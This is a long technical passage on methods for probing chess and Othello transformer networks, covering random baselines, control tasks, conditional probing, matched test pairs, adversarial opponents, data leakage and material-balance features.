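Player rating isn't a board feature, but it shows why a probe's error needs a baseline. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a model with random weights. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close.

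Karvonen then switched to a harder-to-fake task, which was to tell players below 1550 from players above 2050. The trained 16-layer network reached 90.5% and the random one 69.3%. No exact ceiling exists here, because thirty turns of play don't determine anyone's rating. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only make a positive share smaller, so the trained network recovers at least

$$\frac{0.905 - 0.693}{1 - 0.693} \approx 0.69$$

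of what the random one leaves over.

The 69% remains unexplained. Karvonen notes that rating probes on random networks improve with depth, and calls this peculiar. One possible explanation is that stronger and weaker players produce different numbers of captures, checks and castling moves by turn 30, and that each random layer mixes the characters into new combinations that a linear probe can use. The counts of notation signs in the chess cue sets would be a natural baseline.

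### Why random weights preserve tokens and positions

As with parity, a linear probe can recover a lot from the sum of token and position embeddings that enters the first layer, even when those embeddings are random. The residual stream carries that sum to later layers, which only add to it. Random attention heads also spread their attention over all the earlier tokens, which gives each activation a rough record of the moves played so far.

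A token's place can be read from the activations even without place vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) studied transformers without them and scored how strongly the activations at neighbouring places resemble each other. In a network with random weights, the score was 0.39 for the token vectors and at least 0.84 everywhere above the first attention layer. Attention in such a network roughly averages over the tokens so far, and an average over the first 20 tokens shares nearly all its terms with an average over the first 21. The activations therefore change gradually along the sequence, which makes a token's place readable.

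Training can destroy some of this information. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) cites an earlier finding that untrained LSTMs, an older type of network, were better than trained ones for recovering which word was in the input, and explains that the training objective determines what information a network loses. An untrained baseline therefore doesn't measure a starting amount that training only adds to. For ply number or the latest move, the untrained network may well score higher than the trained one. A low baseline also doesn't rule out a simple cue, as the plus sign for check showed.

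Karvonen and colleagues also ran an untrained baseline without a supervised probe. They fitted sparse autoencoders to both trained and untrained networks, then rebuilt the board from dictionary entries that identified a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision.

| Board reconstruction (F1) | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.85 | 0.95 |
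| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These baselines are far lower than 75%, partly because the score ignores empty squares and the precision rule excludes entries that only track the stage of the game. An autoencoder also trains without the board labels, so it can't learn the board from them.

### Random-label controls

A probe with enough weights can fit almost any set of labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with meaningless labels. Their probes read the part of speech of English words from ELMo, a language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

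| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly any assignment of labels to words. Making its hidden layer much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. A small hidden layer is therefore a sensible precaution for anyone who needs a nonlinear probe on a game network.

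Selectivity also differed between networks on which probes were almost equally accurate. A linear probe had an accuracy of 96.3 and a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained network, compared with 96.6 and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

For game networks, the ply number is the obvious variable to randomise over. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that transfers well. Its probes separate a language model's successful hidden states from failed ones. Because the success rate varies with a state's position in the text, a probe could score well using that position alone. The study used two controls, which translate to games as follows.

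- **One random label per ply number.** Every position after 20 plies gets the same arbitrary label, every position after 21 plies gets another, and so on.
- **Real labels shuffled within each ply number.** The label of one position after 20 plies goes to another position after 20 plies, with the training and test games kept apart.

The shuffled control is better for board features. In Othello-GPT, the control with one label per ply would score about 100%, like the coin-toss labels described earlier. A probe that reads disc ownership with 99.6% accuracy would then have a selectivity of −0.4 percentage points, which is absurd. The per-ply control shows that the probe could use the ply number but doesn't establish that it did.

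Shuffling the labels within each ply number keeps each label's share at that ply and breaks every other link between label and position. The control probe can then do no better than guess from the ply number. For the side to move in chess, the shuffle changes nothing because all positions with the same ply number have the same label, so selectivity is correctly zero. For the owner of an Othello disc, the control probe's accuracy should drop to about the position floor of 62%. In the language-model study, selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. It averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

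Both controls cover only one cue. A researcher could in principle shuffle among positions that agree on several cues, but with rich cues nearly every group would contain a single position, leaving nothing to shuffle.

Researchers also disagree about what a control score measures. Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the control on a random model, and accuracy fell substantially, which could not happen if accuracy depended only on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, control accuracy was instead higher on the untrained network, at about 76 compared with 65 on ELMo's second layer, perhaps because their untrained network took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. In both cases, the control score depends on the network as well as the probe, so a difference in selectivity between two networks has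 more than one possible cause.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the task is also too artificial. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but under random labels it always has the same label, and the best model for such a task only memorises. A probe's ability to memorise a table is weak evidence about whether it could compute flips.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a floor from a probe's score can underrate a network that stores only what the cues leave out. For example, a network might record whether each disc has flipped an odd number of times but not who placed it. A probe for the disc's owner that used only these activations would score below the placement floor, even though the network has done the computation of interest.

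Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the cues to the probe. One probe receives the cues and the activations side by side, another receives the cues and a row of zeros, and the result is the difference between their scores:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{cues}, \text{activations}) - \text{score}(\text{cues}, 0)$$

Conditional probing measures only the information a network adds to a baseline, so the score doesn't fall when the network drops information the baseline already contains. In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the individual words faded, while the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network.

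In the imaginary flip network, the combined probe would have to be nonlinear, because a disc's owner is again a product, this time of who placed it and whether it has flipped.

Garg ran conditional probing on Othello-GPT with the placement cues and linear probes throughout:

| | Colour labels | Player-relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cues alone | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations alone | 0.745 | 0.986 |
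| Cues and activations | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain | −0.001 | 0.180 |

With colour labels, Othello-GPT's activations give a linear probe no usable information beyond the cues. With player-relative labels they add 0.180, and the combined probe is barely better than the activations alone, so the activations retain most of the information in the cues. The recovered share, a simpler measure, is good enough here.

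Interpreting a conditional gain requires knowing the headroom, which is the amount the cues left to gain. The gain of 0.180 was most of what was possible, because the headroom was less than 0.2. Garg gives a clearer example from a transformer trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The combined probe recovered 0.95 of the headroom on both kinds of data, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the network's representation had become much worse. For the same reason, anyone comparing a gain in chess openings with one in endgames needs to divide each by its headroom.

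### How far to trust a floor

Every floor depends on the choice of cues. Garg's placement set is the richest set tested that leaves out flips, and Garg points out that adding rough approximations of flipping would raise the floor. For example, a predictor could also use who placed the neighbouring discs, and learn that a disc surrounded by the opponent's later moves has probably been flipped. If that raised the floor to 0.90, the player-relative probe's share would fall from 0.92 to 0.86, and the nonlinear colour probe's from 0.45 to −0.08.

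Cues and stronger predictors can be added until they amount to an Othello program, which brings the floor to 1, and there is no natural place to stop before then. A recovered share therefore always measures how much the network offers beyond a particular summary of the moves, so it helps to choose a summary whose missing part is easy to name, such as flips or captures.

The predictors need enough data as well. A predictor that is too weak or trained too briefly sets the floor too low, which inflates $U$. Training a probe on too little data makes $U$ too small. In Garg's Othello experiment, each floor predictor learned from all the squares together, while each probe learned from a single square, so the comparison probably favours the floor predictors.

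A floor also depends on the set of positions used to measure it. Garg's figures apply to random games. Strong players compete for corners and edges, so the placement cues might predict the board better or worse in their games.

The recovered share becomes erratic when the headroom is small. Garg also looked at published probes that read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. The wording of the conversations alone predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, and the probes scored between 91% and 98%. Dividing the small differences by the small headrooms gave shares from 0.27 down to −1.17, so Garg compares the raw scores for these probes instead. The headroom is also small for side to move in Othello, because the parity rule fails only after an odd number of passes.

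## Building test positions that separate a feature from its cues

A floor estimates how much of a probe's score a cue could explain. Test positions where the cue is wrong as often as it is right usually give more convincing evidence. On those positions the floor drops to chance, so the cue can't explain a score above chance.

### Holding the cue fixed

The simplest method is to compare only positions with the same value of the cue. Suppose the feature is whether White still has both bishops, which is true in 80% of games after 20 plies but only 30% after 60. Answering "yes" at ply 20 and "no" at ply 60 is then right 75% of the time.

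A balanced test set has 500 positions with both bishops and 500 without at each of ply 20 and ply 60. A rule that uses only the ply number must give the same answer for all 1,000 positions at each ply, so it gets 500 of them wrong and scores 50% overall. This also balances parity, because positions with the same ply number have the same parity.

Balancing the labels by ply number can leave other cues in place. White loses a bishop only when Black captures it, so at ply 20 the positions without both bishops tend to have more captures by Black, and standard notation marks each capture with an "x". A researcher can balance the labels within groups that share the ply number and the number of Black's captures. Groups with no captures by Black drop out, because White always has both bishops there. Each extra cue leaves fewer positions per group, so this method works best for one or two strong cues,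 with a floor for the rest.

Davis and colleagues held parity fixed by training separate probes for each part of a move, such as White's destination square or Black's starting square. Ordinary moves by White and Black therefore never share a probe, so good scores are not evidence for player-relative labels over colour labels. The same is true of Karvonen's separate probes for each side.

Holding the ply number fixed doesn't help test for side to move in chess, because all positions at the same ply have the same side to move. A balanced test set also differs from ordinary play, so it makes sense to report the score on ordinary games too.

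### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two games that share a cue but differ in the feature. A rule that uses only the cue gives the same answer for both games, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% if the researcher scores each game separately, and 0% if a pair counts only when both answers are right.

The openings 1.e4 e5 and 1.e3 e5 2.e4 put the same pieces on the same squares, but White is to move after the first and Black after the second. Even the move counters in FEN agree, so the two descriptions differ only in the letter for the side to move. (Some programs also record an *en passant* square after Black's two-square pawn move, although no pawn can capture there.)

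This pair separates side to move from piece placement, which can also be a cue. In quiet openings, for example, White has often moved one more piece or pawn than Black when it is Black's turn. The pair doesn't separate side to move from ply parity, since one game has two plies and the other has three.

In Othello, a pair of games can separate a disc's colour from a record of who played where. Both games below start with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4.

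| Ply | Game A | Discs flipped | Game B | Discs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | E3 | E4 to black | E3 | E4 to black |
| 2, White | F3 | E4 to white | D3 | D4 to white |
| 3, Black | C5 | D5 to black | C5 | D4 and D5 to black |
| 4, White | D3 | E3 to white | F3 | E3 to white |

Each player plays on the same squares in both games, and only the order of two of White's moves differs. The final boards are identical except for E4, which is white in game A and black in game B.

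Garg's placement cues for E4 are identical in the two games. The ply number and the square are the same, nobody has played on E4, and the last move was diagonally next to it, so a predictor based only on these cues must get one game wrong.

Four-move openings are too short for a real test, though. Othello has only 244 legal sequences of four moves, so each appeared about 80,000 times on average in Othello-GPT's 20 million training games, and the model could have memorised the boards. A program can easily generate longer pairs by taking a 30-move game, swapping two moves by the same player, and replaying it. The two games form a pair if every move is still legal, neither player has to pass, and the resulting boards differ. The program should also check that the cues for the square being tested still match between the two games.

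The same idea works for a chess network that reads UCI notation. The games 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nd5 Nxd5 3.a3 a6 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.a3 Nd5 3.Nxd5 a6 contain the same six UCI moves, but the knight on d5 is black in the first and white in the second. Standard notation reveals the knight's color because the "x" shows who captured.

This chess pair is a weaker test than the Othello pair because a rule that assigns each square to the last piece to arrive there gets both games right. The rule fails once the capturing piece leaves that square, for example if the first game continues 4.b3 Nb6.

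Cao and colleagues built a large set of paired Othello move sequences that differ in a single move. In each pair, one move flips exactly one disc, and the other is a legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc. The two sequences share all earlier moves, the player making the move and the player who moves next. In the 1,000 pairs they analysed, the alternative move also changed nothing on any of the eight lines through the disc.

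They considered the move number the strongest nuisance variable, so they took 40 pairs at each of 25 consecutive move numbers. To fill those quotas, they had to collect 4,000 single-flip moves, of which 3,194 had a suitable alternative.

The probe's log-odds that the disc in question was "mine" rather than "yours" differed by 13.98 between the two versions, so the odds were more than a million times higher in one than in the other. Neither the move number nor the turn can explain the gap, because both are the same in each pair. The gap's exact size is less certain because the probe had trained on most of the same games.

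### Different routes to one position

Pairs can also share a position but differ in the moves that lead to it. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 reach the same position, so a network that tracks the board should treat the two sequences alike.

Networks don't always treat a board the same way when different openings lead to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied two versions of Othello-GPT in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. According to Cao and colleagues, the version trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did much better.

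The championship games may have been too few rather than too strategic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) put the number of championship games at about 140,000, compared with millions of random games. Vafa and colleagues' method also needs a probability threshold to decide which moves a network "accepts", and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises that choice as ad hoc.

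Davis and colleagues found contrary evidence. They took 200,000 chess move sequences, grouped them by final position, and kept the positions that at least ten sequences reached. They then measured the cosine similarity between activations within each group and subtracted the average similarity between positions in general.

| Point in the network | Extra similarity within a group |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.04 |
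| After layer 1 | 0.24 |
| After layer 6 | 0.49 |
| After layer 12 | 0.70 |

Davis and colleagues conclude that the network's activations depend on the position and not on the moves that led to it. The trend is striking, but positions in general are a weak baseline. A position that recurs ten times in 200,000 games is nearly always from the opening, so the sequences in a group usually share a ply number and many of their moves. These similarities would make the activations similar even in a network that didn't track the board.

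A better comparison would use other positions with the same ply number and the same moves. The knight games make a small example:

| Game | Moves | Knight on d5 | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nd5 Nxd5 3.a3 a6 | Black | a6 |
| B | 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.a3 Nd5 3.Nxd5 a6 | White | a6 |
| C | 1.a3 a6 2.Nc3 Nf6 3.Nd5 Nxd5 | Black | Nxd5 |

All three games contain the same six UCI moves. Games A and C reach the same position, while A and B share their last move. If the activations depend only on the position, A's should be more similar to C's than to B's. This is a demanding test, because the boards in A and B differ on only one square and encoding the last move may be useful to a network. A probe for the piece on d5 would be easier to interpret than overall similarity.

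Both results can be right, because activations can be much more similar within a group than between random positions and still differ enough to change which moves the network predicts. The networks also differ, since the one Davis and colleagues studied learned from 94 million games.

### Training on early plies and testing on later ones

A transfer test fits the probe on one kind of position and scores it on another. If the probe relied on a cue that works only in the first kind, its accuracy should drop on the second.

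If a chess network has a separate learned vector for every ply, we can fit a side-to-move probe on plies 1 to 40 and test it on plies 41 to 80. The probe can learn the right answer for each of the first 40 plies separately, but this doesn't help it on the other 40, so it should score about 50% on a network with random weights. A high score on a trained network would show that the network represents all even plies in a similar way, although it could still be representing ply parity rather than side to move.

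For disc ownership in Othello, a probe fitted on plies 10 to 29 and tested on plies 40 to 55 can't rely on memorised answers for each ply. The cue predictors need the same split, because the accuracy floor they set may also drop. If the probe fails but a second probe fitted on late plies does well, the network probably stores ownership in a different direction late in the game.

Failures on games longer than any in the training data need careful interpretation. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 plies from their training data, and many of their chess networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. They suggest that the networks don't use a board representation that is independent of sequence length. But their networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game had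 never been trained on moves, so the networks could fail there even if they tracked the board well up to that point.

### Human games and random games

Human games contain many cues that random legal games lack, such as common openings and kings that castle early. A probe fitted on human games can't rely on these cues when it is tested on random games.

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) provides data for such a test. It has 10 million Lichess games in UCI notation, with 75 labels after every ply covering the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, *en passant* and the two move counters. There are three test sets of 10,000 games each: human games, random legal games, and random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones.

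The length matching is important because the human games average 69 plies and the random games 328. Walker and Lyons trained several kinds of network to output all 75 labels, and counted a position as correct only if every label was right. One of the largest, a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet, got these results:

| Test games | Positions with all 75 labels correct |
|---|---|
| Human | 99.96% |
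| Random, human lengths | 98.71% |
| Random, original lengths | 61.19% |

Random moves alone lowered the score by only about one percentage point. Most of the drop came with the longer games, and it may have little to do with the pieces. The network got 99.22% of individual labels right on those games, so a wrong position had only about 1.5 wrong labels on average. Some of those errors could be in the move counters, which reach values in long random games that they rarely or never reach in human ones. Anyone using this data to test a probe should score the squares separately from the other labels.

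Unfamiliar moves can't explain the drop either, since the training data and the random test set contain the same 1,968 distinct moves. However, the combinations of moves and positions are still unfamiliar.

These networks were trained to output the board, so their scores don't show what a network trained only to predict moves represents. The data set is useful for probing mainly because of its labels. Sorting positions by ply number makes it easy to balance a feature. Grouping them by the 64 square labels finds pairs with the same board but a different side to move, such as 1.e4 e5 and 1.e3 e5 2.e4. Adding the side to move, castling rights and *en passant* to the grouping finds different move sequences that reach the same position. A researcher would have to convert the games to standard notation before using them with Chess-GPT.

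### Unusual starts and shifted numbering

Starting a chess game with Black to move would break the link between side to move and parity. Standard notation allows this for set-up positions, with "1...e5" as the first move. But such games would probably be new to Chess-GPT, and it might fail on the unfamiliar format even if it correctly represents whose turn it is.

Shifting the position numbering also breaks the link. In Othello-GPT, this means giving each move the vector for the next place in the sequence. This reverses the parity of the place vectors without changing the moves or whose turn it is. If the network still predicts legal moves for the right player, it doesn't get the turn from those vectors.

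If it fails, the cause could be the reversed parity or the unfamiliar combination of moves and places. Shifting by two places helps to tell these apart, because it restores the correct parity but leaves the combinations just as unusual. Failure only after odd shifts would point to parity, while failure after both odd and even shifts would suggest that the network can't handle the altered input.

The first move should stay in its usual place, because moving it could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the turn. Cao and colleagues report that the activation vector at the first move has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 everywhere else. They describe this position as an attention sink, meaning that it absorbs attention from later moves.

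### Opponents that look for mistakes

Ordinary test games can miss errors because they rarely reach positions where the network is weak. Balogh and Jelasity therefore made 24 chess networks play against opponents designed to cause mistakes. The networks were trained on six data sets using four methods. Each game began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's training data. The opponent played White and chose only legal moves, while the network played Black and always chose its most probable move.

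The strongest opponent checked every legal move and played the one that made the network assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. Other opponents played the move the network considered most likely, the one it considered least likely, or a random one. An opponent won if the network played an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended.

Here are the results for a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, which predicted legal moves 99.86% of the time on ordinary test games:

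| White's moves | Network fails | Illegal move | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's most likely move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 58.0% |
| Network's least likely move | 51.6% | 25.6% | 26.0% |
| Chosen to cause an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 52.7% |

The headline figure is 97.2%, but fewer than half of the games ended with an illegal move. Many of the wrong endings may come from the training data, in which every game was over by ply 150. A network that predicts the end of the game around then has learned how long its training games last, even if the position isn't checkmate or a draw.

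The 44.5% is still much higher than expected from an error rate of 0.14% per move. Games against the strongest opponent lasted about 51 plies on average after the opening, so the network made about 26 moves, and about 3.5% of such games should contain an illegal move. Games against random moves were longer, and the same calculation gives about 7%, fairly close to the observed 9.3%. So the ordinary error rate explains most of the illegal moves against random opponents, but the strongest opponent finds positions where the network is much weaker.

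A network trained the same way on 16 million Lichess games looked far more reliable, failing in only about 39% of games against the strongest opponent. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones, the failure rate rose to 67% after 20 plies, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. These rates also include wrong endings, which are harder to interpret for this network because 70% of its training games ended early, for example by resignation. Even so, the increase suggests that much of its apparent reliability depended on familiar positions.

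Yuan and Søgaard found another large gap between an easy test and a harder one. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1% for predicting one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% for generating two in a row. The two-move error rates are surprisingly high, because a legal first move should lead to an ordinary position in which the next error is also unlikely. Some of the gap may come from the method used to generate the two moves, so this result is weaker evidence than the games against designed opponents.

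### Leaks between training and test data

Splitting the data by game keeps neighbouring positions on the same side of the split, but different games can still share positions. With 10,000 random Othello games for training, almost every four-move opening will appear in the training set, about 40 times on average. By the eighth move there are 390,216 possible sequences, and only a few per cent of the eight-move sequences in the test games will also appear in the training games. In chess, popular openings repeat across games for many more moves.

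Researchers should remove from the test set any position that also occurs in the training set. To find these duplicates, comparing positions is safer than comparing move lists. If a network has similar activations after different routes to the same position, as Davis and colleagues found, a new move order doesn't make the position new to the probe.

The order of the games in a file can also skew the sample. The Othello file that Cao and colleagues used is in alphabetical order and cut off at 45 megabytes, so one of the four possible first moves accounts for only 10.78% of its games instead of the expected 25%. Their loading code shuffled only 10,000 games at a time, so every experiment drew from roughly the same part of the file, near the beginning. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the games, but the new ones came from that same part, so they warn that a different seed is not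 a replication. When two experiments had to use different games, they compared the complete move lists and removed matches.

Leaving out pieces on their starting squares, as Karvonen and colleagues did, removes another source of misleadingly high scores, but it also discards some difficult cases. After 60 plies, for example, the ply number alone isn't enough to predict whether a white rook is still on a1. To keep such cases, a researcher can draw equal numbers of positions with and without the rook on a1 at each ply number. This takes more games, so it is most useful for studying a few squares, while leaving out starting squares is more practical for scoring the whole board.

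## Material balance and other counts, from definition to verdict

Material balance is a more promising feature than side to move. It varies among positions with the same ply number, a program can compute it exactly, and a network that predicts human moves has good reason to track who is ahead. Let $W_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of White's and Black's pieces of type $k$, and let $v_k$ be the value of that type. The balance is

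$$M=\sum_k v_k\,(W_k-B_k)$$

where a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

In the short game 1.e4 d5 2.exd5 Qxd5 3.Nc3 Qa5 4.d4 Nf6 5.Nf3 Bg4 6.h3 Bxf3 7.Qxf3, the material balance starts at zero and changes only when a player captures.

| After | Piece taken | Captures so far (White, Black) | White minus Black | Player to move minus opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.exd5 | Black pawn | 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
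| 2...Qxd5 | White pawn | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6...Bxf3 | White knight | 1, 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 7.Qxf3 | Black bishop | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The piece values are a convention. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) includes code for a material feature that values bishops at 3.25. Under that formula, White ends this game 0.25 ahead because it traded a knight for a bishop. The difference is tiny if the probe predicts a number, but it changes the answer if the probe predicts who is ahead.

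### The balance as a weighted sum of the input

A board-input model receives everything needed for the balance in the simplest possible form. Let $x_{k,j}$ be 1 if the player to move has a piece of type $k$ on square $j$, and $y_{k,j}$ the same for the opponent. The balance for the player to move is

$$M_{\text{own}}=\sum_k\sum_j v_k\,(x_{k,j}-y_{k,j})$$

A linear probe on the raw input can compute material balance exactly by using the piece values as weights. A high probe score ten layers later therefore shows only that the network kept the information. Pins are a better target because they depend on how several pieces line up. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a linear probe on a 270-million-parameter chess transformer identified pinned pieces much better than a probe on the raw board did.

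Even a feature as easy as material balance can look hard to read because AlphaZero's board is turned to face the player to move. Let $M$ be White's material minus Black's, and $M_{\text{own}}$ the material of the player to move minus the opponent's. Then $M=s\cdot M_{\text{own}}$, where $s$ is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is, and a linear probe cannot multiply by $s$. If the turned boards look much the same whoever is to move, a probe for $M$ gets an $R^2$ near 0, while a probe for $M_{\text{own}}$ on the same input gets 1. Reversing the sign of the labels when Black is to move solves this, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* did so for Stockfish's material score.

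Stockfish's piece values also depend on the phase of the game. The engine computes one score with middlegame values and one with endgame values, then mixes them. The mix depends on the material left on the board, as Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) explain in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*.

Suppose White has an extra knight and Black has three extra pawns. If a knight is worth 3 throughout and a pawn is worth 0.8 in the middlegame and 1.2 in the endgame (invented numbers), White is 0.6 ahead in the middlegame and 0.6 behind in the endgame, though the difference in pieces is the same. The mixed score multiplies piece counts by a quantity that depends on the pieces, so it isn't a weighted sum of the planes. Stockfish's score also depends on where the pieces stand, which a probe can account for by giving each square its own weight.

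### AlphaZero's results by layer and training step

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for both kinds of material score. They fitted a separate probe at every layer and at many points in training, counting the raw input as layer 0 and the untrained network as step 0.

Each side's material, counted with the 1-3-3-5-9 values, was easy to read everywhere, including from the raw input and before any training. The difference between the two sides' material became readable only after training, and its score rose with depth.

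This is puzzling, because the difference is also an exact weighted sum of the input. McGrath and colleagues attribute it to their probe's sparsity penalty, and a rough calculation supports them. An exact probe for one side's material needs a weight of 1 on the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 on all 64 squares for the other pieces. These add up to

$$48+64\times(3+3+5+9)=1{,}328$$

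and an exact probe for the difference needs twice that, 2,656. The weakest penalty they tried for numerical concepts was 0.003 per unit of weight, so the exact probe for the difference incurs a penalty of about 8, measured in squared pawns if the labels were in pawns.

A probe that always predicts the average incurs almost no penalty, and its squared error is the variance of the feature. If the standard deviation of the material difference is below 2.8 pawns, the variance is below 8, and always predicting the average beats the exact formula. A spread that small is quite likely in a database of serious games, because strong players rarely play on when far behind. One side's material, however, runs from 39 at the start to almost nothing in some endgames. Its variance is far larger, so the exact weights easily beat the average despite their penalty of 4.

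The rise with depth therefore suggests, as McGrath and colleagues conclude, that the trained network stores the difference compactly, so that a few weights are enough to read it. It doesn't mean that information about who is ahead first appears in the later layers, though a researcher who saw only the low score at layer 0 could easily mistake that score for evidence that the input doesn't reveal the balance.

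Stockfish's material score followed a different pattern. In well-trained networks, the probe's accuracy on the middlegame version of this score peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard the information after using it or store it nonlinearly. Two features called "material" therefore showed opposite trends with depth in the same network, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

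Pálsson and Björnsson used 100,000 positions to fit linear probes to the raw input and the first hidden layer of the small network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions. Every concept they tested, including material, was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. This doesn't show that the layer computes material, because the input may be harder to probe for another reason. It has a separate entry for each combination of king position, piece and square, so a probe on it must learn a great many weights, most of them from few examples.

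### Material in AlphaZero's evaluations

The input says where the queen is but not that a queen is worth more than a pawn. To find out whether AlphaZero had learned this, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's own estimate of the game's outcome, $v$, from the differences in piece counts:

$$\hat v=\tanh\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k+b\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of pieces of type $k$ the player to move has, minus the opponent's number. The analysis used only positions where at least one count differed, and divided each weight by the pawn's. By about step 128,000 of a million training steps, the weights had come close to the values in chess books.

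This is more informative than a material probe on a board-input model, because the input doesn't supply the piece values. There is no reason to expect an untrained network's output to favour queens over pawns.

They also predicted $v$ from six of Stockfish's scores. The weights of material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, after 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and became substantial at around 32,000. The weight of space stayed fairly low, so AlphaZero's early evaluations rested mainly on material. The weight of material later levelled off and then fell as subtler concepts gained importance, according to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com article about the study.

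The games fit this account. The network saved after 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one saved after 16,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who reviewed the games before seeing the other results, thought the earlier network misjudged material in complex positions.

### Capture signs and other cues

A move-sequence model has to work out from the moves which pieces are gone. That makes material balance a much better target for these models, but several cues reveal part of the answer.

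| Cue | What it gives away | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "x" signs by side | How many pieces each player has taken | It doesn't show which pieces |
| Promotions | A gain of 8 for a new queen, marked in both notations | Exact, but rare |
| Who captured last | Who is likely to be ahead during an exchange | After the exchange is over |
| Ply number | How large an imbalance is likely to be; through parity, a little about who is ahead | Mostly silent on direction |
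| Two moves in a row to the same square | That the second move is a capture, even in UCI | Captures elsewhere |

The last cue matters because UCI notation doesn't mark captures. In the example game, the moves d7d5, e4d5 and d8d5 all end on d5. A piece that moves to the square where the opponent's piece has just landed must capture it, so a network can detect both captures by comparing destinations. This method works for all of the game's four captures except 6...Bxf3.

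Capture counting can be surprisingly accurate. Suppose that each capture is equally likely to be White's or Black's, and takes a random piece from the 15 that a player starts with besides the king. The average value of those pieces is $39/15=2.6$, and the average squared value is $175/15\approx11.7$. Multiplying the difference in capture counts by 2.6 then predicts the balance with

$$R^2=\frac{2.6^2}{11.7}\approx0.58$$

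A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.58 would do no better than counting "x" signs in such games. Real games differ from this model because players mostly trade pieces of similar value, which reduces both the count differences and the imbalances. The floor therefore has to be measured on the games in the test set.

Counting captures fails when the players take different kinds of piece. These two games have the same number of plies, with a capture by Black on the sixth and a capture by White on the ninth:

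- 1.b3 g6 2.Ba3 Bg7 3.d3 Bxa1 4.Nd2 a6 5.Qxa1
- 1.b3 g6 2.Ba3 Bg7 3.Nc3 Bxc3 4.h3 a6 5.dxc3

In the first game, White loses a rook and takes a bishop, so the balance is −2. In the second, White loses a knight and takes a bishop, so the balance is 0. Any rule based on the ply number, the capture counts and the timing of the captures must give the same answer for both games.

An early capture on a1 almost always takes a rook, so a predictor that also receives the destination squares could tell the two games in this pair apart. Pairs from later in the game, when rooks have left the corners, are harder to separate this way.

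The capture count can differ from the material balance in sign as well as size. If White has taken three pawns and Black has taken one rook, White is ahead by two captures but behind by two points.

### Exchanges in progress

In the middle of an exchange, the player who has just captured tends to be ahead. White is ahead after 2.exd5 and Black after 6...Bxf3, until the opponent recaptures on the next move. White captures only on odd plies and Black only on even ones, so ply parity gives some information about the material balance.

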